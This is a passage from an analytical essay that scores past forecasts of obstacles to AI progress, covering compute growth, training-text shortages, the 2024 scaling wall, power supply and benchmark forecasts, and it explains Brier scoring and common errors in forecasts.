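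A paper's publication date can be misleading because its evidence may be older. Kebande's paper appeared in September 2026, but the leading models in its chart of slowing growth are GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all from 2023 or 2024. The record ECI score rose by 36 points between the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and September 2026. Someone comparing lists should therefore record the date of each list's newest evidence as well as its publication date.

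Where authors work affects which problems they notice. Kebande, who works at a university, objects that the cost of compute shuts out newcomers and concentrates AI in a few companies. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for one of those companies, worry about whether anyone can keep paying for larger systems. Both lists include cost, but Kebande's concern could come true without slowing progress at the leading companies.

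It is harder to tell how the writers' interests affected their lists. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030* and employs most of the people who wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and strict regulation would hurt the company. Yet both works list regulation as something that could slow AI, while Bengio and colleagues, who write for governments, leave it out of their slow scenarios. Perhaps they see a ban as a decision for their readers rather than something to forecast. The omission may just as well be due to timing, since their report appeared before the companies' pauses of 2026.

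Some disagreements, such as the one over training on AI-written text, would remain even if everyone used the same definitions and the latest evidence. Kebande warns that such training may degrade models, while Epoch AI thinks data may never be a bottleneck if AI-written text proves useful across enough fields. Bengio and colleagues see a risk of model collapse mainly where answers are hard to check, as in creative writing and strategic planning. Experiments in those fields could settle the dispute.

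## Testing old rankings against what happened

Some disagreements about obstacles can now be checked against what happened, because the forecasters gave dates that have passed. Six forecasts made between 2020 and 2025 include shortages of compute, text and power, and a supposed wall in scaling.

### How to score a claim

A dated claim can be scored in four steps:

1. Restate it as an obstacle, a quantity and a date.
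2. Find out what happened, if possible from someone other than the forecaster.
3. Mark the claim right, wrong or not yet due.
4. Check whether progress stopped or only took another route.

The claim "AI is running out of data" has no quantity or date. A checkable version is "by the end of 2025, developers will have trained on all the high-quality public text". The scorer should write this version before looking up the outcome, because afterwards it's tempting to choose wording that makes the forecaster look clever or foolish.

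The fourth step matters because an obstacle can appear when predicted but have little effect on progress. If training text had run out in 2025 and developers had kept making progress through reinforcement learning, the forecast about text would have been right, but it would have been wrong to infer that AI would stall.

### Compute growth that couldn't last

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser predicted that this trend would break within two to three years, and certainly well before 2026.

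Lohn and Musser gave three reasons, which they didn't rank. The first was cost. At constant prices, by May 2023 a training run that followed the trend would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. The second was chip supply, since by the end of 2025 one run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. The third was engineering, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip and the traffic between hundreds of chips was getting hard to manage.

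They were right that growth in training compute would fall behind its earlier trend. If the trend had continued, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have used about 9e25 FLOP. GPT-4, released more than a year later, used about 2e25. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known run was about 900 times smaller than the trend implied.

Whether growth in training compute slowed depends on the trend used for comparison, though. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* finds that training compute had doubled every six months, or quadrupled every year, since deep learning took off. Compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or 4.2-fold a year, so growth did not slow relative to that slower trend.

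Lohn and Musser also correctly predicted that AI progress "will not grind to a halt", but they were less accurate about where it would come from. They expected it to depend far more on efficiency and on models tailored to particular uses than on massive increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in talent rather than just outspending rivals on computing power. They also suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to products built on GPT-3. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their paper and used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3.

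CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI?*, an announcement for a talk by Musser, repeats the claim without its baseline. It says only that growth in the computing needs of the largest models is slowing down. A reader who doesn't know about the 3.4-month trend would probably compare this with the usual fourfold growth and be misled.

Asya Bergal of AI Impacts did a similar calculation in 2020 in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, where she asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. She examined three reasons for thinking it was: experts disagree with short forecasts, compute will run out, and current methods won't be enough.

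On compute, she started from a training run that cost about $10 million in 2018. If spending alone had to sustain 11.5-fold annual growth, the cost of a run would reach about $200 billion by 2022, or 1% of the US economy. She doubted that chips would get cheap enough to avoid this, so she expected compute growth to slow. But she wasn't sure that progress would slow much, because better algorithms might compensate. Both judgements have held up so far, although the second was too uncertain to be much of a test.

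Bergal's evidence on experts shows how much an extrapolation depends on the period it is based on. In one survey, people who had worked in their part of AI for at least 20 years said it had come 5% to 10% of the way to human level in that time. At that pace, human-level AI is centuries away. The same method put it 36 years away when applied to a later survey, which included people with only a few years in the field. Bergal attributed the difference to slow progress during much of the earlier period and a recent increase in pace.

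Bergal thought there was too little evidence to say whether current methods would be enough, and hoped the next five years would clarify this. Those years only partly did, because models keep setting records but LeCun still disagrees about where they will lead. Bergal declined to answer her own 5% question, which has a 2040 deadline.

### Text that was supposed to run out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. By extending the growth of training sets, the researchers got a median date of mid-2024, with a 90% interval ending in about September 2025. They expected low-quality text to last until at least 2030. They reasoned that training sets were growing much faster than the supply of text. The full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), adds that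 data would then become the main bottleneck and AI progress might slow.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarizes the paper's 2024 revision, gives a new median date of 2028 for running out of text, and an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. The date moved because the estimated supply grew. Researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. They had also shown that a model can train on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

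Together, these findings raised the estimate of the stock 10- to 25-fold. Training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would take 2.6 to 3.7 years to grow that much. Adding this to mid-2024 gives a date between early 2027 and early 2028, which accounts for most of the revision.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast the demand for training text well but badly underestimated the supply. In 2022 they estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. The largest training sets did reach roughly that size by 2024, but more usable text was still available.

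The new date depends on how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. They often train a smaller model on more text than is most efficient, because a smaller model costs less to run. Epoch AI calculated that text would run out in 2027 if developers exceeded the most efficient ratio of text to model size by a factor of 5, and in 2025 if they exceeded it by a factor of 100. One version of Llama 3 exceeded it by a factor of 10.

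The old date also kept circulating after Epoch had stopped believing it. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual survey of the field, reported in April 2024 that companies could run out of text within months. Epoch's director was already saying there would be enough for another five or six years.

### The wall of late 2024

Late in 2024, journalists reported that bigger training runs were producing disappointing models, and many people concluded that scaling had hit a wall. Epoch AI notes that the reports cited researchers at the leading companies, who were in a position to know. But the conclusion didn't specify a quantity or a date, so anyone scoring it has to choose both.

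GPT-4.5's test scores show no sign that larger training runs have stopped bringing the usual gains. Across many models, Epoch AI found that ten times the training compute went with scores about 14% higher on a test of difficult science questions and 19% higher on a mathematics test. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used about 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4o used about as much as GPT-4, the expected gains from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would be 18% on the science test and 25% on the mathematics test. The actual gains were about 20% and 26%. GPT-4o's compute isn't public, so the close match is partly luck.

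The other version, that AI progress would stop or slow sharply, is wrong, because the ECI has since risen by about 14 points a year, faster than before 2024.

The reports were still partly right, since OpenAI later improved on GPT-4.5 with a model that probably took much less training compute. Making the pretraining run as large as possible was no longer the best use of OpenAI's money, at least for a while. The alternative was reasoning models, and OpenAI had released its first ones that September, before the reports appeared.

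### Power first, and the benchmarks

In August 2024, Epoch AI named power as the constraint likely to bind first and estimated that about 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States by 2030. The estimate started from 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and implied growth of about 47% a year. At that rate, capacity would reach about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025 and 9.5 GW at the end of 2026.

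The estimates in the section on electric power are far higher, at 15 to 22 GW for the end of 2025. If the US share has stayed the same, the US total is now 20 to 30 GW, so the country may have reached the level forecast for 2030 four years early. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, because the later one covers every chip sold, while the 3 GW covered only the computing equipment in AI data centres. But even half the later estimate would be slightly above the forecast path.

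Epoch AI had called its growth assumption "arguably conservative" and said cloud companies could give AI a larger share of their power if AI proved profitable. It expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW to be possible by 2030, and two sites passed 1 GW in 2026.

The ranking is for 2030, but it looks doubtful because memory chips are probably scarcer than power in late 2026. Epoch deserves credit for naming high-bandwidth memory as a limit on chip production two years before the shortage. The largest training runs were larger than projected when their size was last known. Fourfold growth from mid-2024 implied 2e26 FLOP by mid-2025, and Grok 4 used about 5e26.

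Forecasts that nothing will get in the way can also be scored. In September 2025, Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores on several benchmarks and extended them. On those curves, AI would solve SWE-bench (real software bugs to fix) in 2026, RE-Bench (research engineering tasks that take a person about eight hours) in 2027, and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) as early as 2027.

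AI models mastered FrontierMath sooner. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on its hardest tier in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that solving the hardest problems in an earlier version would, in the near term, basically take an expert, or something like a graduate student working with AI and other software.

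The SWE-bench forecast is harder to judge because the benchmark was faulty. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still have scored only about 84%. Some models had also seen problems from the benchmark during training, which pushes scores up. Epoch had warned that errors in a benchmark can make a perfect score unreachable, but a forecast that AI will "solve" a benchmark still needs to state what score would count.

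| Claim | Original reasoning | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, 2020: compute growth will slow within 20 years | Spending can't keep rising 11.5-fold a year | Growth of four- to fivefold a year | Right so far |
| Examined by Bergal, 2020: human-level AI is over 20 years away | Expert opinion, compute, weak methods | Still disputed | Not yet due |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022: the 3.4-month doubling ends by early 2025 | Cost, chip supply, engineering | Largest known run 900 times below trend by mid-2025 | Right |
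| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022: high-quality text runs out before 2026 | Training sets grow faster than text | Far more usable text than estimated | Wrong |
| Epoch AI, 2024: text runs out between 2026 and 2032 | Same, with a larger supply | Training sets mostly secret | Not yet due |
| Press, 2024: scaling has hit a wall | Disappointing new models | ECI rose faster than before | Wrong about progress, partly right about pretraining |
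| Epoch AI, 2024: about 30 GW for US AI by 2030 | Growth plans of utilities, minus other uses | Perhaps 20 to 30 GW already | Not yet due, probably too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024: power limits training runs first | Smallest of four calculated limits | Memory probably scarcer | Not yet due, doubtful |
| Epoch AI, 2025: SWE-bench solved in 2026 | Extended trend in scores | Benchmark found faulty | No fair verdict |
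| Epoch AI, 2025: FrontierMath solved in 2027 at the earliest | Extended trend in scores | Hardest tier saturated in September 2026 | Wrong, too cautious |
| Epoch AI, 2025: RE-Bench solved in 2027 | Extended trend in scores | Open | Not yet due |

### Scoring probabilities

"Right" and "wrong" are crude marks, because they treat someone who was 60% sure the same as someone who was 99% sure. The Brier score takes confidence into account:

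score = (probability given − outcome)²

A forecaster's score is the average squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of a chip shortage next year and a 20% chance of a ban, while another gives 60% and 40%. If the shortage happens and the ban doesn't, the first forecaster, who was more confident, gets the better score: (0.01 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.025, compared with 0.16 for the second. If neither happens, the first gets the worse score, 0.425 compared with 0.26.

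Most lists of obstacles can't be scored this way because they contain no probabilities. Other claims have a probability but no date. For example, Villalobos and colleagues cite Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data. That estimate can never be proved wrong because the stagnation could always come later.

A forecast given as an interval can be converted into a probability. If the 90% interval for when high-quality text would run out ended in September 2025, with 5% left over on each side, then Villalobos and colleagues gave a 95% chance that it would run out by then. It didn't, so their forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible. That is harsh, because they had said that the interval assumed no major improvement in how efficiently models use data, and that the real uncertainty was very high. But people who cite an interval tend to omit such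 caveats.

The same researchers also made a forecast that the formula can score. Based on a poll of Epoch's staff, they gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The forecast will score 0.04 if that doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, provided people in 2040 can agree on what "significantly" meant.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

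A good warning may turn out false because people acted on it. Epoch AI expected this to happen with warnings about a shortage of text. Laboratories had spent far more on compute than on data, and Epoch thought that if data became scarce, they would move money into synthetic data and other remedies, which would probably work.

Any forecaster whose predicted obstacle didn't stop progress can say that the obstacle was real but people worked around it, so this claim needs evidence. The scorer should check whether people changed their plans because of the shortage, and how much that cost them. In the case of power, companies are paying extra to generate electricity on site because grid connections take too long, so the obstacle was real even though compute kept growing.

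The 2022 forecast about text mostly fails this test. Filtered web pages were already useful in 2022, but the forecasters didn't know it yet, so they made an ordinary mistake about supply. Training on the same text several times is a better candidate because, according to Villalobos and colleagues, the researchers who tested it in 2023 were studying ways to cope with scarce data.

A scorer can calculate where the quantity in a 2030 forecast should be by now, as with the 9.5 GW above, but a forecast that is off course halfway through can still come true. If a financial crash stopped construction next year, the 30 GW forecast might turn out to be accurate even though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

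Secrecy makes some claims impossible to check. For most recent models, outsiders have to estimate training compute from hints about chips and training time. Epoch makes many of those estimates, and it also made three of the six forecasts scored here. Independent measurements would make its verdicts more convincing, though I'm not suggesting that Epoch is dishonest, and it has publicly corrected its own mistakes.

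The six forecasts aren't a fair sample either, because they are ones people still discuss. People tend to remember a forecast because it was strikingly right, strikingly wrong or quoted in the press. If 200 people each name an obstacle and a year at random, a few will be right by chance. A fairer test would score every dated forecast from one source over one period.

### Typical errors

The most common error in this small set of predictions is treating the end of one trend as the end of progress. Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months, and pretraining became a less attractive investment, but the best models kept improving.

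Forecasters also tend to underestimate supply because they count only what is usable under current practices. Villalobos and colleagues counted text that developers already considered good, and Epoch extrapolated from the growth plans of utilities that had not yet seen the full demand. The supplies of text and power both proved larger once people had a reason to look for more.

How much such a mistake matters depends on how fast demand is growing:

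error in date, in years = log(error in supply) ÷ log(yearly growth in demand)

Errors and growth are both written as factors here, so a tenfold mistake is 10 and growth of 47% is 1.47. On the 3.4-month trend, a tenfold mistake about the number of chips moves the predicted date by only about 11 months, so Lohn and Musser could be badly wrong about chip supply and still be nearly right about timing. The same mistake moves the date by 2.6 years for text, where demand grows 2.4-fold a year, and by six years for US power on Epoch's 47% path. A precise date for a power shortage therefore deserves more suspicion than a precise date for the end of a very fast trend.

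Lists also miss obstacles. Few named memory before the shortage of 2026, and hardly any seem to have named ordinary processors. The safety pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were also a surprise, but they caused so little delay that leaving them out barely affects any verdict, while leaving out memory matters more. A forecaster can allow for such gaps by adding "something not on this list" as an entry and giving it a probability like the rest.
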